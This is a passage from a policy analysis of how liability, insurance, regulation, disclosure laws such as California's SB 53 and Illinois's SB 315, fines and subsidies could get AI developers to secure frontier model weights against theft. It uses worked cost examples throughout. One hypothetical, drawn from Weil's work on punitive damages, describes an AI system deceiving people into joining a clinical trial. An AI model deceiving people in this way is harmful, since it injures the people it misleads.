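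Ramakrishnan makes the general argument with a different example, which also shows a limit of liability. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can cut this to 1 percent for $10 million, to 0.5 percent for $50 million, or to 0.1 percent for $200 million. He says negligence liability gives it a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger options. It would pay $50 million to avoid liability, because the cheapest option leaves it with a total expected cost of $60 million. But it would not pay $200 million to avoid a $60 million cost, because no liability rule can make a company spend more on care than it expects to lose without that care.

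*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than a negligence rule when care costs money rather than effort. This is partly because victims cannot recover money that a company has already spent on precautions. The effect would be tiny in the weights example, where the developer spends millions and has $200 billion to lose.

### Punitive damages for near misses

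Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe, even if none occurred. They would do so when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the same failure could easily have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system deceives people into joining a clinical trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each of the 100 people harmed would receive an equal share, $20 million, in punitive damages.

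Applied to weight theft, the punitive damages only need to cover the part of the catastrophe that the developer couldn't pay for:

1% × ($1 trillion − $200 billion) = $8 billion

If the developer paid about this much extra after every theft that didn't lead to a catastrophe, its average damages would rise from $4 billion to $12 billion, and it would spend $240 million. If courts held it liable for only one theft in five, they would need to make it pay about $59 billion for a theft that did $2 billion of ordinary harm. The developer could pay this, but a judge might well refuse to order it.

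American law makes even the smaller sum hard to award. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. Weil acknowledges both problems but says state courts or legislatures could change the rules.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil answers that every policy on catastrophic risk, including regulation, needs such an estimate. Liability could also keep most of its benefit when juries are wrong. Suppose the true chance is 1 percent. If the developer always has to pay and expects juries to estimate 5 percent, it spends about $460 million. If it expects them to estimate 0.1 percent, it spends about $150 million. Either way, society would save more than $690 million of the possible $800 million.

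A more basic problem is that the proposal relies on near misses, and Weil concedes that it works badly if small disasters rarely come before large ones. Companies might also focus on preventing the small disasters that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large ones. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he acknowledges this danger and wants punitive damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

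Weight theft fits that condition unusually well, because the same break-in can lead to either outcome and the same security measures prevent both. It fits the need for near misses less well, because a thief who copies the weights and then does nothing visible with them has created a serious risk but hasn't hurt anyone who could sue.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with higher coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up the money instead, couldn't deploy the model. To cover theft, the requirement would have to begin before deployment, since a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist.

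An insured developer can still have a reason to invest in security, because the insurer can charge less for better security. Suppose a policy covers all the harm to outsiders. If the developer spends $40 million on security, a fair premium is $1.2 billion a year (10 percent of $12 billion). If it spends $240 million, a fair premium is $240 million (2 percent of $12 billion). Spending the extra $200 million on security would save the developer $960 million in premiums.

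Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how good the developer's security is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that it tends to weaken care when insurers can't observe that care. If the premium didn't depend on security, the developer would have no reason to spend more than $40 million on it, compared with the $140 million it would spend if it had no insurance and always had to pay up to $200 billion itself.

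Insurers could send experts to inspect a developer's systems, but because there are no confirmed thefts, they would have no record of losses to base a premium on. One insurer might put the yearly chance of a theft at 2 percent and another at 10 percent, and their premiums would differ by a factor of five. Even a premium that is too high can improve security if it falls when the developer adds better controls. Insurers can learn something about those controls from test attacks, without waiting for a real theft.

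State-backed attacks are harder to insure against. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging of these attacks from their standalone cyber policies. A developer could therefore be insured against theft by criminals but not by the states that worry governments most. If a policy covered only criminals, the insurer and the developer might argue for years about who the thief was.

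Congress could forbid such exclusions, but insurers might then refuse to sell the policies. It could also have the government share the largest losses, as it did for terrorism in 2002. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does something similar for nuclear power by requiring insurance and limiting what operators have to pay beyond it. Weil rejects this model for AI because it leaves the public to bear the worst losses, the ones he most wants developers to prevent. Charging developers a premium based on their security would avoid some of that problem, but the government would then need to inspect them much as a regulator does.

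A rule could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. If the developer in the example needed enough assets to pay $500 billion instead of $200 billion, and courts always held it liable, its spending would rise from $140 million to $184 million. Shavell warns that such rules can keep companies with few assets out of activities that would benefit society. A requirement large enough to matter here would exclude almost every new competitor, and none of today's developers could easily set aside $1 trillion.

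None of these repairs would help if the developer couldn't afford security good enough to stop the thief. Weil, who wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, accepts that developers may be unable to keep out state hackers even if they are liable. He suggests that protecting frontier models may need some required controls and direct help from government security experts. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, gives a more general reason to combine liability with regulation. Regulators don't know enough to set the right standard for every company, and liability is too weak when victims don't sue or can't collect, so using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

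## Which rules or public funds would close the gap?

A government can act before anything goes wrong by charging developers for running a high risk, requiring a certain level of protection, making them publish what they do to protect their weights, or paying for part of the work. In the weights example, raising security spending from $40 million to $240 million a year saves society $800 million but leaves the developer $160 million worse off. To get the developer to spend the extra money, a policy has to offset that $160 million loss or make the spending mandatory.

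### A charge or a required level

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares two ways of controlling a firm. A regulator can put a price on something harmful, for example by taxing each ton of pollution, and let the firm decide how much to emit. Or it can fix the amount. The two give the same result if the regulator knows everything, but not if the firm knows its own costs better than the regulator does.

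A theft costs outsiders $12 billion in the example, so each percentage point of yearly theft risk costs them $120 million. The regulator could charge the developer that much per point, require it to spend $240 million on security, or cap the risk at 2 percent. The table shows the total expected cost to society if the regulator assumes that α, the effectiveness of each dollar spent on security, is 0.1, and the developer knows the true value. The total excludes the charge because it only moves money from the developer to the government.

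| True α per million dollars | No rule | $240 million required | Risk of 2% required | Charge per point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $4,011 million | $2,078 million | $2,650 million | $1,481 million |
| 0.1 | $1,290 million | $490 million | $490 million | $490 million |
| 1 | $410 million | $266 million | $274 million | $157 million |

The charge does best because the developer adjusts its spending to what it knows. If security works badly, the 2 percent limit makes the developer spend $2.4 billion, far more than the protection is worth. If security works very well, the developer wastes most of the $240 million that the spending rule requires.

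Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is:

Advantage of a price = σ² × (C″ − B″) / (2 × C″²)

C″ is how fast the cost of each further unit of protection rises, B″ is how fast its benefit falls, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of the next unit. A price is better when the cost rises faster than the benefit falls. If the unit is a percentage point of theft risk, B″ is zero, because each point removed saves outsiders the same $120 million.

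If uncertainty about the harm is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, it gives a regulator no reason to prefer a charge to a requirement, or the reverse. A regulator who thought outsiders would lose only $2 billion would set either one too low, and the developer would spend $102 million in both cases.

A serious practical problem with the charge is that nobody can measure theft risk to within a percentage point. A small error in setting the charge can also make it fail when protection is all-or-nothing, a case that Weitzman's smooth curves leave out. The $1 billion program against state attackers saves the developer only $400 million, so a charge for going without it has to exceed $600 million. A regulator who thought the program cost $900 million might set the charge at $550 million and get no protection. A requirement to buy the program wouldn't depend on such a precise cost estimate.

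### Controls, results and plans

A prescriptive rule requires developers to use specific security controls. RAND's 262 controls for security level 3 (SL3) could become such a rule with little change. Inspectors can check whether staff use hardware keys far more easily than they can estimate the chance of a theft. Developers also wouldn't decide whether to adopt the controls, so it wouldn't matter that they ignore outsiders' losses.

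However, a list of controls protects against the attackers it was designed to stop. RAND's list covers organized criminals and insiders, so a developer could install all 262 controls and still be vulnerable to attack by a state. Lists also go out of date, and a company that has installed every listed control has no legal reason to look for weaknesses the list misses.

A performance-based rule requires a result, such as resisting a given class of attacker, and leaves the method to the developer. This suits companies with different systems and rewards anyone who finds a cheaper defense, but the result is hard to check. If a regulator hired a team as good as the real attackers to make 20 independent attempts, a developer with a 10 percent risk of a breach per attempt would withstand all 20 about 12 percent of the time, while one with a 2 percent risk would fail at least once in about a third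 of cases. Few teams outside the intelligence agencies could imitate a state attacker at all.

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, describes an alternative in which the regulator requires each firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. Food safety rules do this when they require a factory to identify where contamination could enter. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries in which firms differ a great deal and regulators can't easily measure results. Both conditions hold for model weights. But a developer may still plan to spend $40 million, because that amount is best for the developer. Requiring a plan helps companies that haven't thought about the problem more than those that have and decided that others would bear the losses.

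The European Union mixes all three approaches. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the code chooses a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do.

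The developer must then meet the goal using a list of controls. It must keep a register of every device that stores weights, encrypt them to at least a 256-bit standard, and check at least every six months who and what has access. It can replace a listed control with another that serves the same purpose. Before it sells the model, it must report to the AI Office how its measures meet the goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's 2024 study.

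The code's weak point is that developers choose their own security goal. A developer that doesn't expect a state to attack it can leave states out. That makes the rule less strict, because a performance-based rule requires only that the developer meet the goal. The code also tells signatories to go ahead with a model only if the risk from theft is acceptable, with a margin for error, but signatories write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves. How strict the code is in practice depends largely on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge their choices.

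The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This is sensible because stealing such a model adds little harm. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, the duty to protect a model could lapse within months of its release. The developer would save little, though, because it would still have to protect newer models on the same systems. A model that is less capable overall but unusually good at designing pathogens should not qualify for the exemption, but the code doesn't make clear whether it would.

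Developers don't have to sign the code and can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The European Commission can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that shape expectations elsewhere.

### Disclosure and audits

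California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is mainly a disclosure rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists model weights among the subjects a company must cover. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework describing their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders.

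The California law doesn't require any particular level of security. A California Assembly analysis of the bill says developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. They must also comply with their own frameworks, which gives the law some force but encourages vague promises. A company that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 has broken the law, but it probably wouldn't have if it had promised "industry-standard protection".

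The law makes it harder for a developer to weaken a promise quietly. Within 30 days of a material change, the developer has to publish the new framework and a justification. It can redact details to protect its security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is unavoidable because thieves can read the published framework. A developer can still state which class of attacker it aims to stop without revealing how its defenses work, and a state that believes the claim may be less inclined to try to steal the weights.

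SB 53 does little to uncover thefts. Developers must report the theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign agency copied a company's best model, the company might not have to report it unless someone was hurt, so the public record of thefts could stay as empty as it is now. A better rule would require a confidential report of any unauthorized access to weights, even if no one had used them yet.

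Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

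The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the engrossed version of the bill, an earlier text than the one the governor signed. It repeats California's wording on weights and the injury condition for reporting thefts, but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted framework, though the developer may require her to read it on site without taking notes.

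The audit checks whether the company keeps its promises, so a developer that promises little and does it would pass. Akerman, a law firm, compares the approach to securities law, which makes companies tell investors the truth without deciding which companies are good investments. Audits could still help with competition, because some developers would protect their weights if they had believable evidence that their rivals were doing the same. Anthropic admits it often lacks such evidence. A published audit is better evidence than a company's own word, provided that it isn't too heavily redacted.

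Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that disclosure isn't enough. The advocacy group preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature had passed, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections. It wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce minimum standards. That would fix the problem of weak promises, but the agencies would have to decide how much protection to require.

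### How large would a fine have to be?

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Illinois bill has the same cap for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If these laws required $240 million of security, a developer that stopped at $40 million would save $160 million a year, so California's attorney general would have to establish more than 160 violations each year to make underspending unprofitable. The fines may still persuade companies to publish required documents, since publishing one is cheap.

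The chance of punishment matters as much as the amount. If regulators catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $320 million, or $1.2 billion for the all-or-nothing program.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.8 billion for a developer with $60 billion in revenue. The maximum fine would be enough to get that developer to spend $240 million if its chance of paying the fine was above 9 percent, and to fund the $1 billion program if the chance was above a third. The Commission might fine far less than the maximum for a first offense, and it can't punish a developer for missing a goal the developer didn't have to set.

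### What Congress is considering

Several federal proposals would regulate frontier models, but the available accounts contain little about protecting weights. The closest is the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards on how to keep foreign actors from exploiting American models. This part of the bill concentrates on distillation, which mostly requires different defenses from weight theft.

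A voluntary standard doesn't change the developer's costs or losses, but it can help a company that wants to protect itself and doesn't know how, or give a court a benchmark for judging a careless company. The UK government published one in January 2025, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, and intended it as the basis of a global standard. The American bill would give NIST 180 days to start talking to companies but sets no deadline for finishing the standards on model protection.

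The American AI Security Act would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review models before release. MeriTalk describes these as reviews of dangerous abilities and mentions no duty to protect the weights. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A court might read that duty to include secure storage, but a developer could design a product well and still fail to secure its weights. Anthropic has also written a bill, which Baker Botts summarizes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The summary mentions safety plans, which could cover weights, and outside evaluators, but no duty to protect weights.

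A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and reports of cybersecurity incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

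| Proposal | Duty to secure weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Defense Act | None; voluntary standards, mainly on distillation | Introduced October 22; referred to the House science committee |
| American AI Security Act | None reported | Introduced November 10; referred to two House committees |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | None reported | No text seems to be public |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None reported | Private draft shared with members of Congress |
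| FRONTIER Act | None reported, though it covers incident reports | Under revision |

Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass.

Most of these proposals focus on release, which is too late for weight security because a thief can take a model as soon as it exists. The NSA review could even extend the period when a model is most valuable to a thief, because the model might sit unreleased on the developer's servers for up to 60 more days. The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. If either overrode SB 53 without an equivalent provision, the United States could lose its clearest disclosure rule on weights. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws.

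### Paying for security

A government that buys AI services can refuse to buy from a developer with poor security. For the $240 million program to be worthwhile, the government contract has to bring the developer more than $160 million a year in profit. At a 50 percent margin, that requires $320 million in annual sales, about half a percent of the developer's revenue. The $1 billion program requires $1.2 billion in annual sales.

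The security terms in a government contract have to cover every copy of the weights. Otherwise the developer could keep one copy in a guarded building for the government and leave other copies poorly protected. A contract also doesn't affect a developer that doesn't want government business.

A subsidy avoids that problem by paying for security directly. To get the developer to spend $240 million a year, the government would have to cover 96 percent of the cost, because outsiders bear 96 percent of the loss. This would cost the government $230 million a year, some of it for security that the developer would have bought anyway. Subsidizing only spending above the first $40 million would reduce the bill to $192 million, but the government would have to know how much the developer would have spent without the subsidy. A developer that pays only 4 cents of each dollar also has an incentive to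 classify other expenses, such as office locks and laptops, as weight security.

Subsidies work better for all-or-nothing protection. The developer would pay up to $0.4 billion for the $1 billion program, so a public contribution of just over $0.6 billion would be enough. Even if raising each tax dollar costs the economy another 25 cents, that adds only about $150 million to the cost of a program whose net gain to society is $9 billion.

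Public research may be cheaper still, because every developer can use the results. Suppose five developers each need the program. Subsidizing them all would cost about $3 billion. If $500 million of public research into chips and building designs brought the program's price below $0.4 billion, each would buy it without a subsidy. No developer would fund that research alone, since it would pay the whole cost and save at most $0.4 billion. The five might fund it together, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

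The government could help developers directly with classified warnings about attackers, staff vetting, and test attacks by government hackers, which developers can't easily buy elsewhere. Existing public funding mostly goes to other things. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in 2027. At least $5 million of that would pay for AI-assisted security testing of civilian agencies' own systems.

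### Which causes each instrument addresses

A policy can work well against one cause of underinvestment and do nothing about another. A subsidy pays for guards, but it doesn't make up for customers lost to a delay. A rule that applies to every developer addresses the delay, but it may require something no developer knows how to build.

| Instrument | Harm to outsiders | Competition | All-or-nothing defense against states | Poor information |
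|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Strong, if the listed controls are worth their cost | Strong among rivals it covers | Only if the list is complete | Developers learn what to install |
| Performance-based rule | Strong, if someone can test the result | Strong among rivals it covers | Strong on paper, very hard to test | Developers have a reason to find out what works |
| Disclosure rule | Weak without lawsuits or public pressure | Rivals can see each other's promises | Weak | Strong, if it covers thefts that have hurt nobody yet |
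| Fine or charge | Strong, if it matches the harm | Strong, if it exceeds the gain from cheating | Nothing until it passes a threshold | Weak |
| Audit | Depends on the rule it enforces | Rivals can trust each other's promises | Weak without expert testers | Strong |
| Voluntary standard | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate, and cheap |
| Contract condition | Strong, if the contract is large enough | Only among companies that want the contract | Strong, if the contract is very large | Moderate |
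| Subsidy | Strong | Weak, if security causes delay | Strong | Weak |
| Direct government help | Moderate | Weak, unless it also saves time | Strong | Strong on state attackers |

Governments can combine these options, and some combinations are hard to avoid because an audit needs a standard and a required level of security needs a penalty. Three combinations are the strongest candidates for the main approach.

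### A required level for every developer

One argument for requiring a set security level, such as SL3, is that the technology exists and there are only a few developers to inspect. A common rule also removes the fear of falling behind a less careful competitor. Companies may welcome such a rule. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously. But that bill called for an audit of the companies' own promises, and they might like a demanding standard less.

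Regulators could make large mistakes and still do some good. In the original example, any spending requirement between $40 million and $1,240 million leaves society better off than no rule, though $240 million is best. If a theft would cost outsiders only $2 billion, requiring $240 million is exactly as good as having no rule, because the extra security costs as much as the harm it prevents. If the developer would lose $15 billion from a theft, it already spends more than $240 million, so the rule has no effect.

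Delay is a bigger danger than wasted money. A rule that applies to all developers keeps careful ones from losing customers to careless ones, but every developer's customers may have to wait longer for better models. If a new model would give customers $1 billion of extra value a month, a one-month delay costs more than the $800 million the rule saves in a year.

Tsoy finds a similar trade-off for ordinary AI mistakes. In his model, minimum safety levels increase investment, but strict ones cut profits and may drive the developer out of the market. He contrasts this with a model by Laufer and colleagues in which weak rules lower investment. Neither result applies directly to theft, where the risk of a catastrophe is the main reason to accept some lost profit.

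The rule's coverage should also depend on how dangerous a model's theft would be. California and Illinois cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed this threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Requiring SL3 for all 200 would make companies guard many models even though thieves could download equivalents for free. Adopting the EU's exemption for models with such equivalents would help, as would updating the rule regularly. California's technology department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

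Crowell & Moring note that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. A foreign company that wants American customers would therefore have to comply, though regulators would find it much harder to inspect a data center abroad than to read a document about it. A foreign developer that serves only its home market can ignore the laws. If it has an equally capable model and protects it badly, strict American rules improve safety less.

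### Disclosure backed by liability

A regulator who doesn't know how much security is enough could let the developer decide and require disclosure of the consequences if it decides badly. Victims could then use that evidence to claim damages, and the prospect of paying them would give the developer a reason to act on what it knows.

The developer in the example spends $71 million on security when damages are capped at $200 billion and courts hold it liable for one theft in five. If mandatory theft reports and audits raised this to one theft in two, its average damages per theft would rise from $0.8 billion to $2 billion, and it would spend $102 million. The total expected cost to society would fall from $846 million to $661 million a year, a saving of $185 million. The reports and audits would probably cost far less than that.

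Existing laws supply part of this arrangement. SB 53 doesn't limit anyone's rights under other laws, so a victim could show a jury the framework that the developer published and then ignored. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about compliance and protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers. These protections could bring to light thefts that a company would rather not investigate, since its engineers may know about them.

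This approach is the least likely to require too much security, because it doesn't mandate a particular level. Foreign developers can publish frameworks as easily as American ones, but an American court may struggle to collect damages from a company with few assets in the United States.

Liability fails mainly against theft by states. If a foreign agency steals the weights secretly, there may be no report, no plaintiff and no damages, so the developer has no more reason than before to buy the all-or-nothing security program. Requiring the developer to publish which attackers it can't stop would at least let the government know where it needs to help.

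### Public defense against states

Countries don't usually expect companies to defeat foreign intelligence services on their own. Shipping companies likewise handle their own routine security but rely on the navy to deal with hostile warships. If theft of weights by a state is viewed the same way, the government should pay for the protection that mainly serves national security, and the developer should defend itself against criminals.

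The economic case for public funding is strongest where developers have the least private incentive to invest in security. The developer refuses the $1 billion program because it would lose $0.6 billion, even if it fully understands the danger. RAND warned in 2024 that sufficient security would take investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". Public money can make up the difference without a lawsuit or proof that a theft took place.

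Intelligence agencies know which states are attacking and how, but they know much less about how a developer trains its models. If they design the defenses alone, they may produce a very secure system that researchers work around. A program run jointly with the developer's engineers has a better chance of working, though the developer will have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much help it needs.

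Public funding doesn't put domestic developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones, as a costly rule might. But it is worth less if a rival abroad has an equally capable model that a thief could take instead. A 50 percent chance of that theft cuts the program's expected savings from $10 billion to $5.2 billion, still well above its price. At 90 percent, they fall to $1.36 billion, and a modest overrun would make the program cost more than it saves. A state also gains little from stealing a model if its own companies have already built an equivalent one.

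The government could also overspend because nobody knows how much the program would cost. At the $18 billion implied by Ladish's guess, the program would cost more than it saves. The cheapest way to find out the actual cost is to build one small facility, perhaps to RAND's design for data centers that only run finished models, and have the NSA try to break in before the government pays for more.

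Taxpayers may reasonably object to buying security for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The government could instead fund it through a levy on frontier developers. The Illinois bill already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, in shares set by the state agency. A similar federal charge could pay for shared research and test facilities, and no developer could save money by leaving the others to fund them.
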